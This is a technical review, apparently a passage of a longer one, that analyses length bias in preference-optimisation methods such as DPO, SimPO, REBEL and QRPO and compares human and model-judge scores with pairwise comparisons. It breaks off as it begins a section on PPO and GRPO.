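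The length correction can give a policy a higher score for writing too much. It estimates what the policy would score at the reference policy's average length, but if the policy almost always writes longer answers, few of its answers are near that length to support the estimate. For example, one QRPO run on Llama and Magpie-Air had an average reward of 0.1790, below the best DPO policy's 0.1943, but its corrected reward was 0.1994, above DPO's 0.1904. The selection rule excluded this run because its uncorrected reward was too low.

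A straight line also describes only roughly how reward depends on length, because the relation found by Zhao and colleagues weakens for long answers, where such a correction matters most. ArmoRM's input was limited to 2,048 tokens in this experiment, so it scored the longest answers on incomplete text.

### The length slopes

To look for length bias, Matrenok and colleagues had each algorithm's best policy answer the test prompts and plotted the implicit reward of each answer against its standardised length. They fitted a straight line and computed the Spearman correlation. They did this for all four combinations of model and dataset, using Llama on Magpie-Air as the main example.

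DPO showed the positive slope that Park and colleagues had found in 2024. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its slope was the same. According to the caption of the main plot, QRPO and REBEL showed no length trend, while the text describes their length bias as much less than that of DPO and SimPO.

The steepness of such a line depends on $\beta$, because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio. In the main example, $\beta$ was 0.000001 for the selected REBEL policy and 0.01 for the DPO policy, so DPO's line would be 10,000 times as steep if both policies had the same log-ratios. The Spearman correlation is safer to compare because this scaling does not affect it.

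The correlation still has the weaknesses of any length slope measured on a policy's own answers. Matrenok and colleagues selected the policies by reward rather than matching them on distance from the reference policy, so a difference in that distance could explain part of the difference in correlation.

An average standardised length above zero could partly reflect a difference in sampling temperature. The reference answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, and the trained policies' answers at 0.6 or 0.7, which gives less varied text. This difference applies to all four algorithms, so it matters little for comparisons between them.

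### Chat performance

The table shows each policy's AlpacaEval 2 results in percent, with the length-controlled win rate first and the ordinary win rate second.

| Policy | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
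| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

With Llama, QRPO had the highest win rates on both datasets, with or without a correction for length. With Mistral, this lead mostly disappeared. After the correction, QRPO was 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on Magpie-Air and tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. A lead of 0.4 points means little, since two evaluations of the unchanged Mistral starting model also differed by 0.4 points. Without the correction, QRPO was about three points behind DPO and SimPO on Magpie-Air, and about two behind DPO on UltraFeedback.

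The ArmoRM rewards on the test prompts tell a similar story. This table gives the length-controlled reward first and the ordinary reward second.

| Policy | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1904 / 0.1943 | 0.1493 / 0.1491 | 0.1898 / 0.1901 | 0.1465 / 0.1480 |
| SimPO | 0.1975 / 0.1976 | 0.1535 / 0.1539 | 0.1879 / 0.1884 | 0.1478 / 0.1472 |
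| REBEL | 0.1889 / 0.1937 | 0.1488 / 0.1487 | 0.1884 / 0.1864 | 0.1466 / 0.1457 |
| QRPO | 0.2005 / 0.1972 | 0.1556 / 0.1504 | 0.1893 / 0.1886 | 0.1470 / 0.1469 |

QRPO never had the highest ordinary reward. SimPO had the highest with Llama, though its lead on Magpie-Air was negligible, and DPO had the highest with Mistral. REBEL had the lowest in all four settings. These results are surprising if binary labels discard important information, because QRPO and REBEL trained directly on the ordinary ArmoRM score. The claim that QRPO gets the best rewards depends on the corrected figures for Llama.

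### Long answers from QRPO

QRPO's result with Llama on UltraFeedback is the clearest sign that a policy without a steep length slope can still write long answers. Its ordinary win rate of 65.6% is 15.8 points above its length-controlled rate, by far the largest difference in the table, so it probably wrote much longer answers than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The other three policies in the same column had ordinary win rates below their length-controlled rates.

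For ArmoRM, the correction had the opposite effect, raising QRPO's reward from 0.1504 to 0.1556. Both corrections make sense if the policy wrote long answers, the AlpacaEval judge favored them, and ArmoRM scored the longest ones lower.

The selection rule contributed to this. On the validation prompts, three of the six QRPO data settings reached almost the same ordinary reward: 0.1503, 0.1502 and 0.1497. The rule selected the setting with 0.1497 because its corrected reward, 0.1517, was the highest. If Matrenok and colleagues had selected by ordinary reward alone, they would have reported a different policy, one whose reward hardly changed after the length correction. The correction for the selected policy was also unstable, adding 0.0020 on the validation prompts and 0.0052 on the test prompts.

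The training data also differed. The selected QRPO policy was trained on UltraFeedback's own answers after the preliminary supervised training, while the DPO, SimPO and REBEL policies were trained on the starting model's answers. QRPO's lead in this column therefore reflects both the algorithm and the data, although every algorithm could have used either kind of data.

The main example, Llama on Magpie-Air, is the cleanest of the four comparisons because all four selected policies used the same answers and the same preliminary training. Even there, QRPO's ordinary win rate was 5.9 points above its corrected one, and DPO's was 6.0 points above. For SimPO and REBEL, the two rates differed by less than a point. The size of the AlpacaEval correction therefore groups QRPO with DPO and REBEL with SimPO, whereas the length slopes group QRPO with REBEL and DPO with SimPO.

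The two groupings are consistent, because a length slope does not measure how long a policy's answers are. A developer who switches from DPO to QRPO to get shorter answers may not get them.

### Programming problems

Matrenok and colleagues expected training on scores to have a larger advantage in programming, where the share of tests that a program passes is a natural absolute reward. They used LeetCode problems, 2,641 of them for training, with a median of 100 tests each. The model wrote 20 solutions to each problem, and the researchers grouped these solutions into ten random pairs. QRPO also used the 20 scores to estimate its quantiles.

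The average share of tests passed was 32.7% for QRPO, 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO, compared with 20.9% for the starting model. Supervised training on correct solutions alone gave 18.8%.

QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is uncertain. On the validation problems, DPO passed 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. Each half of the test set had just over 110 problems. If the pass rates of individual problems vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, the sampling error of an average over 110 problems is almost 4 points, which is larger than QRPO's lead. Comparing the methods on the same problems reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

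The result for REBEL is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation that QRPO did better because the baselines converted rewards into preferences. REBEL skips this conversion and uses the difference between the two pass rates, but it still did worse than DPO, which uses only which pass rate was higher. Keeping more of the reward signal was therefore not enough to improve performance. The programming experiment did not measure length bias.

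### How robust the scores were

The explanation for the length slopes assumes that ArmoRM's scores resist length bias. In their appendix, Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that length bias remained on answers unlike those in UltraFeedback, and that they observed it in their own experiments. They therefore introduced the length-controlled reward.

Magpie-Air's answers came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, not from the older models that wrote UltraFeedback's. The premise that ArmoRM doesn't favour long answers is therefore least certain for Magpie-Air, the main example. If ArmoRM did favour them there, a policy that faithfully learned its scores should have favoured them too, and the weak length slopes of QRPO and REBEL would need an explanation other than robust scores.

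The corrected rewards suggest that some length bias remained. On Llama and Magpie-Air, the length correction lowered DPO's reward by 0.0039 and REBEL's by 0.0048, probably because both policies wrote longer answers than the reference policy and ArmoRM scored these higher. By this measure, REBEL gained at least as much from length as DPO. Part of the gain could be legitimate, since the longer answers may have been better.

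Turning a reward model's scores into preference labels may not always lose the model's robustness either. Zhao and colleagues trained DPO policies on labels from their length-corrected scores, and these policies gave less verbose answers. However, SimPO's result shows that shorter answers do not rule out a positive length slope.

### What QRPO and REBEL have in common

REBEL learns from pairs, so training on one answer at a time cannot explain the reduced length bias in both methods. This is consistent with the paper's claim, which is about using the reward, not single answers. The two are easy to confuse because the paper emphasizes pointwise rewards elsewhere.

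They don't obviously share a detailed signal either. On Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues used only one reference answer per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. QRPO therefore trained on a binary signal in the main example, as DPO did.

The two binary signals carry different information because QRPO's label compares each answer with a random answer from the reference policy, not with the other answer in the pair. The two answers in a pair get different labels only if the reference answer's score falls between theirs, which is more likely when their scores are far apart. Averaging the labels over many similar prompts therefore recovers the difference in quantile between good and bad answers.

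The preference dataset mentioned earlier gives a rough idea of how often the labels differ. Its average quantile was 0.91 for chosen answers and 0.45 for rejected ones. If Magpie-Air had the same averages, both answers would get a 1 in 45% of pairs, both would get a 0 in 9%, and the labels would differ in the remaining 46%. DPO would treat every pair as a clear win.

The two label values also had very unequal effects. With $\beta=0.0003$, the value for the selected policy, the target implicit reward is 0.0024 for an answer with a quantile of 1 and −0.9976 for an answer with a quantile of 0. At the start of training, the squared loss therefore pushes a losing answer down about 410 times as hard as it pushes a winning one up. QRPO learned almost entirely by making answers less likely if they scored below a reference answer. This is very different from reproducing a detailed absolute score.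 It also differs from REBEL, which raises one answer and lowers the other with equal force.

So if losing the reward signal causes length bias, the harmful loss must be more specific than the conversion of numbers to binary labels. It could be the loss of information about gaps, which QRPO's random comparisons preserve on average.

### Few near-ties, and what gap sizes would have to do

Each pair in Magpie-Air consists of the best and worst of five answers, so near-ties, where a tiny length bonus in the scores can decide the label, should be rare. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, two random answers differ by less than half a standard deviation 28% of the time, while the best and worst of five are that close only about 0.3% of the time.

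Selecting extreme answers can also widen the length difference within pairs. But all four policies in the main example learned from the same pairs, so a wider difference alone cannot explain why their slopes differ.

What remains is the variation among large gaps. A short calculation shows when it would matter. Write $g$ for the score gap in a pair and $\Delta$ for the winner's length minus the loser's. At the start of training DPO gives every pair the same weight, while REBEL weights pairs in proportion to $g$. If a policy can only raise or lower the log-ratios of all tokens together, DPO pushes it towards longer answers in proportion to the average of $\Delta$, and REBEL in proportion to the weighted average

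$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[g]}=\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\Delta)}{\mathbb{E}[g]}$$

REBEL pushes less towards length than DPO only if the covariance is negative, meaning that longer answers tend to win by smaller gaps than shorter ones do. The 80/20 example had this property, but ordinary data might not. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, longer answers win by larger gaps, and REBEL's weighting would strengthen the push towards length.

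Magpie-Air and ArmoRM are public, so anyone could compute this covariance without training a model. A clearly negative value would be good evidence for Matrenok and colleagues' proposed explanation, at least for REBEL, while a positive value would count against it.

### Squared or logistic loss

QRPO and REBEL train on graded rewards with a squared loss, while DPO and SimPO train on preference labels with a logistic loss. The experiment included no method that uses a squared loss with preference labels, such as IPO, or a logistic loss with graded rewards, such as the KL version of RPO. Either the loss or the signal could therefore have produced the difference in slopes.

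The settings of the selected policies narrow this down somewhat. These are the values for Llama on Magpie-Air:

| Policy | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 160 |
| SimPO | 10 | 0.000001 | 160 |
| REBEL | 0.000001 | 0.0000003 | 764 |
| QRPO | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 160 |

REBEL's squared loss sets a finite target for the difference in log-ratio between two answers, but in this experiment the target was too large for any training run to approach. A score gap of 0.05, which is typical for ArmoRM, gives a target of 50,000. If the policy had already separated two such answers by 100, REBEL's push to separate them further would have weakened by only 0.2%. DPO's push would have weakened by almost half, because its weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27.

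In this experiment, REBEL's squared loss put practically no limit on the margin, and DPO's logistic loss slowed down much sooner. The logistic loss's unlimited margin is therefore a poor explanation for DPO's steeper length slope. This somewhat supports the explanation based on the signal, because the main difference between DPO and REBEL early in training is the weighting by gap size.

The shape of the loss could still matter later in training, because DPO comes to concentrate on pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly and REBEL does not. If a policy learns to favour length first, the pairs it ranks incorrectly will mostly be those in which the preferred answer is shorter, so concentrating on them should reduce length bias. But it could also have effects that are harder to predict, and SimPO also differs in that it averages over tokens.

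Adding IPO to the experiment would be most informative with $\beta$ as small as REBEL's. IPO would then weight all pairs equally throughout training and differ from REBEL only in not using the size of the reward gap. Training the KL version of RPO alongside DPO would test the effect of the reward gap with a logistic loss.

Every selected $\beta$ in the table is at one end of the range that Matrenok and colleagues tried for that algorithm, so better values may lie outside it. A different $\beta$ could change how well a policy performs and how far it moves from the reference, which could in turn change its length slope. REBEL also trained almost five times as long as the others before reaching its best checkpoint.

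### One training run per setting

The error bars in the paper cover only part of the uncertainty. Matrenok and colleagues had each policy answer the evaluation prompts three times and report the variation between these rounds, or the benchmark's standard error for AlpacaEval. They did not repeat the training, because 225 runs per algorithm already took a lot of compute. A second run with the same settings but a different order of examples might produce a policy with a different slope.

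This could affect QRPO more than the other methods. On Magpie-Air, QRPO's label for a training answer depends on a single random reference answer, so repeating the whole procedure would change many of the labels. DPO's labels would stay the same because they come from fixed scores.

The slopes come from 16 selected policies, one for each algorithm in each combination of model and dataset. The 225 runs per algorithm make it more likely that each algorithm had good settings, but they are not 225 measurements of length bias. Measuring the correlation for all the runs and plotting it against each policy's distance from the reference would show whether DPO and SimPO have more length bias at every distance or only in the policies with the highest reward.

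## Scores or comparisons from people and from model judges

The training methods discussed so far all start from judgements that people or models have already made. As the HelpSteer2 annotations showed, a direct comparison can contain information that two ratings lack, because people comparing two answers do not necessarily score each one and subtract. Determining which kind of judgement is more useful therefore requires measurement.

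### Why researchers turned to comparisons

People use rating scales differently. Suppose answer A deserves 5 points out of 7 and answer B deserves 4. A strict rater takes one point off every answer, and a lenient rater adds one. If the strict rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B, A gets 4 and B gets 5, so the worse answer gets the higher score. If either rater compares both answers, A wins, because the same offset applies to both.

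A comparison cancels a rater's offset because the same person judges both answers, so subtracting that person's two scores cancels it too. Unlike subtraction, a binary verdict also removes differences in how widely people spread their scores. One rater might score two answers four points apart and another one point apart, but both name the same winner.

Researchers were already studying reinforcement learning from preferences instead of absolute rewards by 2012. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare short clips of behaviour instead of the whole runs used in earlier research. This gave them about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier researchers had collected, for less than 10 times as much human time. Whitfill and Slocum write in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025)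 that alignment researchers have since avoided asking people for numerical scores because they worried about noise, calibration and mental effort.

### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested some of these worries in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each experiment's 100 participants either to answer every question with a number or to see the questions in pairs and pick the one with the larger answer. They then converted the numbers to comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

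| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparison | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
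| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. For the taglines and search results, which have no known correct answer, "error" means disagreement between participants. Part of the time saved may come from participants giving one response per pair instead of two.

These results concern the accuracy of the winner, but a score also contains information about the size of the difference. Shah and colleagues therefore compared how well each method recovers the underlying qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgements. They assume that every judgement has independent, normally distributed noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons, and that the judgements are spread evenly over the items or pairs. With the best estimation method, the average squared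 error per item in the worst case is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\ \text{ for scores, and between }\ 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ and }\ \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ for comparisons.}$$

The number $\kappa$ depends on how large the differences in quality can be relative to the noise in comparisons, and is at most ¼. As judgements accumulate, both errors shrink at the same rate, so collecting more does not change which method is better. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also finds that the choice between methods depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

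However, the theorem gives no practical threshold. Since $5/\kappa^2$ is at least 80, it guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons. For two items, a standard calculation of statistical information gives a more useful threshold. If the items are nearly equal in quality, one comparison is more informative about their difference than two separate scores when the comparison noise $\sigma_o$ is less than 1.13 times the score noise $\sigma_c$. People who compared the items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting would have a $\sigma_o$ of 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, so asking them for the scores would be better.

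Comparisons also become less informative as the difference in quality between two answers grows. A judge who names only the winner gives 64% of the information that a numerical report of the difference with the same noise $\sigma_o$ would give when the answers are equally good, 13% when the true difference is $2\sigma_o$, and 1.5% when it is $3\sigma_o$. Comparisons are therefore good for ordering similar answers but poor for measuring how much better a clearly better answer is.

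In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the responses of five workers at a time. The squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores, and for piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. Scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this difference is far smaller than the variation between groups of workers. The researchers advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This is harder with open-ended questions to a language model, because they often have no known correct answer and each comparison requires reading two long texts.

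### What if comparisons are biased too?

The noise in this model averages out to zero, but real ratings can be systematically distorted. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how such distortions affect a policy. In a contextual bandit, a policy sees a situation and chooses one action, much as a language model sees a prompt and gives one answer. In the paper, the policy has to learn from a fixed set of ratings or preferences.

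One model of human ratings allows an annotator's average rating to be any increasing function of the true reward, subject to some technical conditions. If the function is the square of the reward, for example, true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The ranking stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, which can make the better action harder to identify from noisy ratings.

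Ji and colleagues find a better performance guarantee for learning from preferences than from ratings when ratings have an extreme bias and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model without bias. This provable advantage disappears when they give preferences the same bias and uncertainty as ratings. Their theory therefore favors comparisons only if people are less biased when they compare than when they rate, which is plausible given the Mechanical Turk results but needs checking for each task.

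In this setting, the policy can choose the best action in each situation independently, so a correct ranking is enough. A ranking may not be enough for a language model, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and improving one answer can make another worse.

### What binary comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary comparisons cannot settle trade-offs between prompts. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. The table adds a second set of preferences, which agrees with the first about the better answer to every prompt.

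| Prompt | Better answer | Size of the advantage, first preferences | Size of the advantage, second preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| First style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Better model overall** | | **A, by 99.6** | **B, by 0.1** |

Both sets of preferences produce the same three labels. An algorithm that sees only these labels must choose the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This is essentially the proof of their impossibility theorem: no algorithm using only such labels can pick the best available model for every combination of preferences and available models.

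The conclusion holds only if choosing among the available models involves a trade-off. If a single model could give the best answer to all three prompts, the labels would be enough to find it. The labels must also be consistent and compare only answers to the same prompt. If an annotator could compare across prompts, one more binary judgement, that fixing the medical error matters more than both style improvements together, would settle the question.

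Noisy preference labels could in principle also show how much better one answer is than another, because under the Bradley–Terry model an answer with a larger advantage wins more often. Whitfill and Slocum reply that almost everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the two errors would look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often an answer would win.

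They argue for measuring how much better one answer is than another, not for scoring single answers as such. They reject ordinary rating scales because a step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as a step from 4 to 5. They also prove that changing the scale of the rewards separately for each prompt can change which model is best. QRPO changes the scale in this way when it replaces rewards with quantiles. Although it trains on single scored answers, it gives the best and worst answers to a trivial prompt the same values as the best and worst answers to a medical prompt.

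### Asking people how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much better one answer was than another by asking annotators how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace one with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, each about two answers, so the data are graded pairs. Annotators reported informally that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. Because the payments were hypothetical and people may not use a common unit consistently, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

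They then trained models with cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO), which has the same squared loss as REBEL but takes the target differences from people. In the first test, a policy could only mix two models that differed on three prompts, so it was feasible to ask annotators which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model that annotators liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO did so in 92% and DPO in 33%. This is the most direct evidence for their argument, although a full training run involves trade-offs across far more than three prompts.

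A second test took all judgements from a reward model. CDPO was given the reward differences and DPO only their signs, and CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward with a version of Mistral 7B. Matrenok and colleagues made nearly the same comparison when they trained REBEL and DPO on ArmoRM's scores, but in their chat experiments REBEL reached a lower reward than DPO. The benefit of using reward differences therefore depends on the reward model, the data or the training settings.

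With the human judgements, CDPO and DPO produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When cases were weighted by the amount people would pay, CDPO did better, at 56.7% to 52.8%. CDPO also did better where Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the difference between the answers as substantive (47.2% to 44.8%), but DPO did better where it classified the difference as stylistic (66.7% to 55.6%). This fits the concern that binary labels direct training towards superficial improvements, but the stylistic category does not separate length from tone or formatting.

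### How often ratings and rankings disagree

If people had one stable opinion of each answer, scores and comparisons would differ only in how much detail and noise they contain. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked this in *Peering Through Preferences* by collecting both kinds of judgement independently for the same answers. Alpaca 7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better answer in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings to rankings.

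Ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures include pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which makes the disagreement look more severe than it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated most answers 5 or 6, so ties between ratings were probably common. But if both methods had picked at random among the three outcomes (a win for either answer or a tie), they would have disagreed 67% of the time, so the agreement was poor.

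Part of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. In a separate check of rankings, a fourth human annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half an agreement. The pairs with conflicting judgements were also closer in perceived quality than the rest. But Bansal and colleagues found signs that people also look for different things when scoring than when comparing. In some cases, annotators rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison, so their comparisons were less superficial than their scores.

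In the rankings, preferred and rejected answers did not differ clearly in length, whether people or GPT-3.5 ranked them. However, answers were limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for a preference for very long ones.

The choice between ratings and rankings also affected the evaluation of trained systems. The researchers fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its rankings, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people ranked the selected answers, the ranking-based system led the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based system led it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the ranking-based system led by 4 points and the rating-based system by 5. An evaluation can thus favour the system whose reward model was trained on the same kind of judgement.

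### Grading two answers side by side

A judge can see two answers and still give each its own score. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models that judged how native-like answers sounded in 47 language varieties. In the pointwise version, the judge saw one answer and graded it from 1 to 5 using written criteria. In the pairwise version, it saw both answers and graded each on the same scale, without picking a winner.

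The researchers compared the judges' grades with human grades for 1,766 pairs, using Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. Grading side by side improved Macro-F1 for all eight judges, most for the small model Qwen3-4B (from 23.1 to 35.5) and least for GPT-4.1 (from 32.2 to 38.5). When the researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the grades, side-by-side judges agreed with people in 50–59% of cases, compared with 37–45% for pointwise judges.

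Showing judges a second answer helped more than showing them three graded examples, which improved pointwise Macro-F1 by 1.0 to 8.1 points. Written grading criteria added 4.3 points on average for pointwise judges but only about 1 point for side-by-side judges. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that judges need either a detailed scale or another answer to anchor their grades.

Part of the advantage may come from the human grades, because the annotators had also graded the two answers together. If seeing a strong answer made them harsher on a weak one, a model that saw both could reproduce that effect, unlike a pointwise judge. The results show that scores can benefit from comparison, but not that a binary verdict is better than two scores.

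A reference answer can also provide an anchor. In Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each instruction, and 11 less capable models used it to choose between two other answers. Across five datasets, they agreed with human verdicts 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% when they used the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Agreement between the judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%.

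Shi and colleagues use comparisons in their main experiments, but they report that references also improve the scoring of single answers. A pointwise judge can therefore get some of the benefit of a second answer without comparing the candidates. The gain depends on how the judge uses the reference. Older prompts that supplied the same references with less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

### Verdicts that change when the style changes

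The evidence against comparisons comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), who measured in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* how easily style can sway a model judge. They had the judge choose between pairs of MT-Bench answers, either by comparing them directly or by scoring each from 1 to 7. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again.

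Averaged over four Llama and Qwen models, the verdict changed in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of comparisons between separate scores. Each rate was nearly the same across all three styles. Prolixity alone changed 35.2% of direct verdicts and 9.25% of score-based ones.

Tripathi and colleagues define prolixity as more words and more complex vocabulary, but they did not test length separately. They asked the rewriting model for dense, expert-level language and did not ask for extra length. In one example, a 12-word sentence about people boarding a bus became a 20-word sentence about an "initial embarkation". The experiment therefore suggests that scores resist wordy writing better than comparisons do, but it does not show how much of the effect is due to length.

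A changed verdict is also not always a mistake, because MT-Bench has no objectively correct verdicts and a rewrite may make an answer clearer. The researchers addressed this with 400 instructions whose formatting requirements a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When two answers both met the requirements and differed only in style, judges who scored them separately gave equal scores in 85–93% of cases. Judges who compared them directly declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although they had that option.

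Frequent ties make scores stable, but a judge that gave every answer a 4 would also be stable without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested answers that broke one, two or all three requirements. When no style was added, both methods usually recognised the better answer. When the worse answer was more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two requirements, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. The stability of separate scores against assertiveness was therefore not just a failure to distinguish answers. The researchers did not repeat this test with wordy answers.

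Direct comparisons can also contradict each other. In another test on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the 70B version did so in 7.6%. Scoring each answer separately cannot produce such contradictions as long as each answer keeps the same score.

### Comparing steps instead of labelling them

There is evidence that training on comparisons can reduce superficial errors in reasoning tasks. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers usually train it on data that labels each step separately as correct or incorrect. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that 73% of the steps in PRM800K, a common training set, are correct, although only 14% of the full solutions are. A model trained on these labels learns to score uncertain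 steps as correct, so it accepts steps that are plausible but wrong.

PRISM pairs a correct step with an incorrect one that follows the same earlier steps, and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. Raising both scores equally does not lower this loss, so training does not reward a general tendency to label steps as correct. PRISM also creates harder pairs in which the incorrect step is a later step from the same solution, since even a true statement is a wrong next step if it comes too early. It presents the pairs in order of difficulty.

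| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Comparisons, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Separate labels, 132,000 examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (comparisons, harder pairs, ordering) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The labels are binary in every row, so these results concern the number of steps per training example, not graded scores. Training on comparisons reduced the share of incorrect steps the model accepted by more than training on separate labels did, even with far fewer examples. The model also rejected more correct steps, as it would if training had simply lowered all its scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM still balanced the two errors better across acceptance thresholds, so lower scores overall do not explain the whole improvement.

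A small Qwen model trained with GRPO using PRISM reached 42.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 31.2% using the original reward model. Accuracy also rose on two harder tests, AMC (from 3.6% to 9.6%) and MATH-500 (from 14.2% to 15.8%), but fell slightly on two others.

### Two different tests of a judge

Seeing two answers made model judges more accurate in *MENLO*, while comparing answers directly made them easier to distract in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues. These results can both be true because a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is separate from its resistance to superficial features.

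Results from Shi and colleagues show that the two diverge even among judges that all compare two answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the same 11 models with four different prompts. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer is often superficially appealing, while the other datasets contain more ordinary answers.

| Prompt | LLMBar-Adversarial | LLMBar-Natural | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF |
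|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 61.7% | 83.1% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| HREF | 54.0% | 84.1% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| PrePAIR | 71.5% | 81.7% | 72.6% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| RefEval (with reference) | 74.9% | 86.8% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% |

The HREF prompt was more accurate than the LLMBar prompt on all four ordinary datasets, but 7.7 points less accurate on the adversarial one. With PrePAIR, the judge lists the faults of each answer separately before comparing them. This was 9.8 points more accurate than the LLMBar prompt on the adversarial dataset, but 1.4 to 2.0 points less accurate on three of the ordinary ones. Examining each answer separately may therefore make a judge less prone to distraction, even if it then compares them. The judges did better on both kinds of data when they had a reference answer.

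A judge used for training needs to be accurate on more than ordinary answers, because the policy changes the answers it has to judge. A judge that is right 80% of the time on the starting model's answers can still reward padding once the policy has learned to write it. But a judge that ignores padding and cannot recognise a better explanation gives the policy little to learn from.

Testing for length bias would require the same judges to both score and compare the same answers. The test would need some pairs that differ only in padding and others in which the longer answer is better. Researchers could measure both overall accuracy and the accuracy gap used in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* to distinguish a judge that is not swayed by length from one that gives many ties.

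## Answer length in online reinforcement learning with scored answers

Absolute rewards are not enough to prevent length bias. PPO and GRPO train on scores for single answers that the policy has just written, and they can still make answers longer without good reason, either because the scores favour length or because of how the loss weights long answers.

### How PPO and GRPO use a score

PPO's additional network, the value network, predicts the average reward $V(x)$ of the policy's answers to a prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this prediction:

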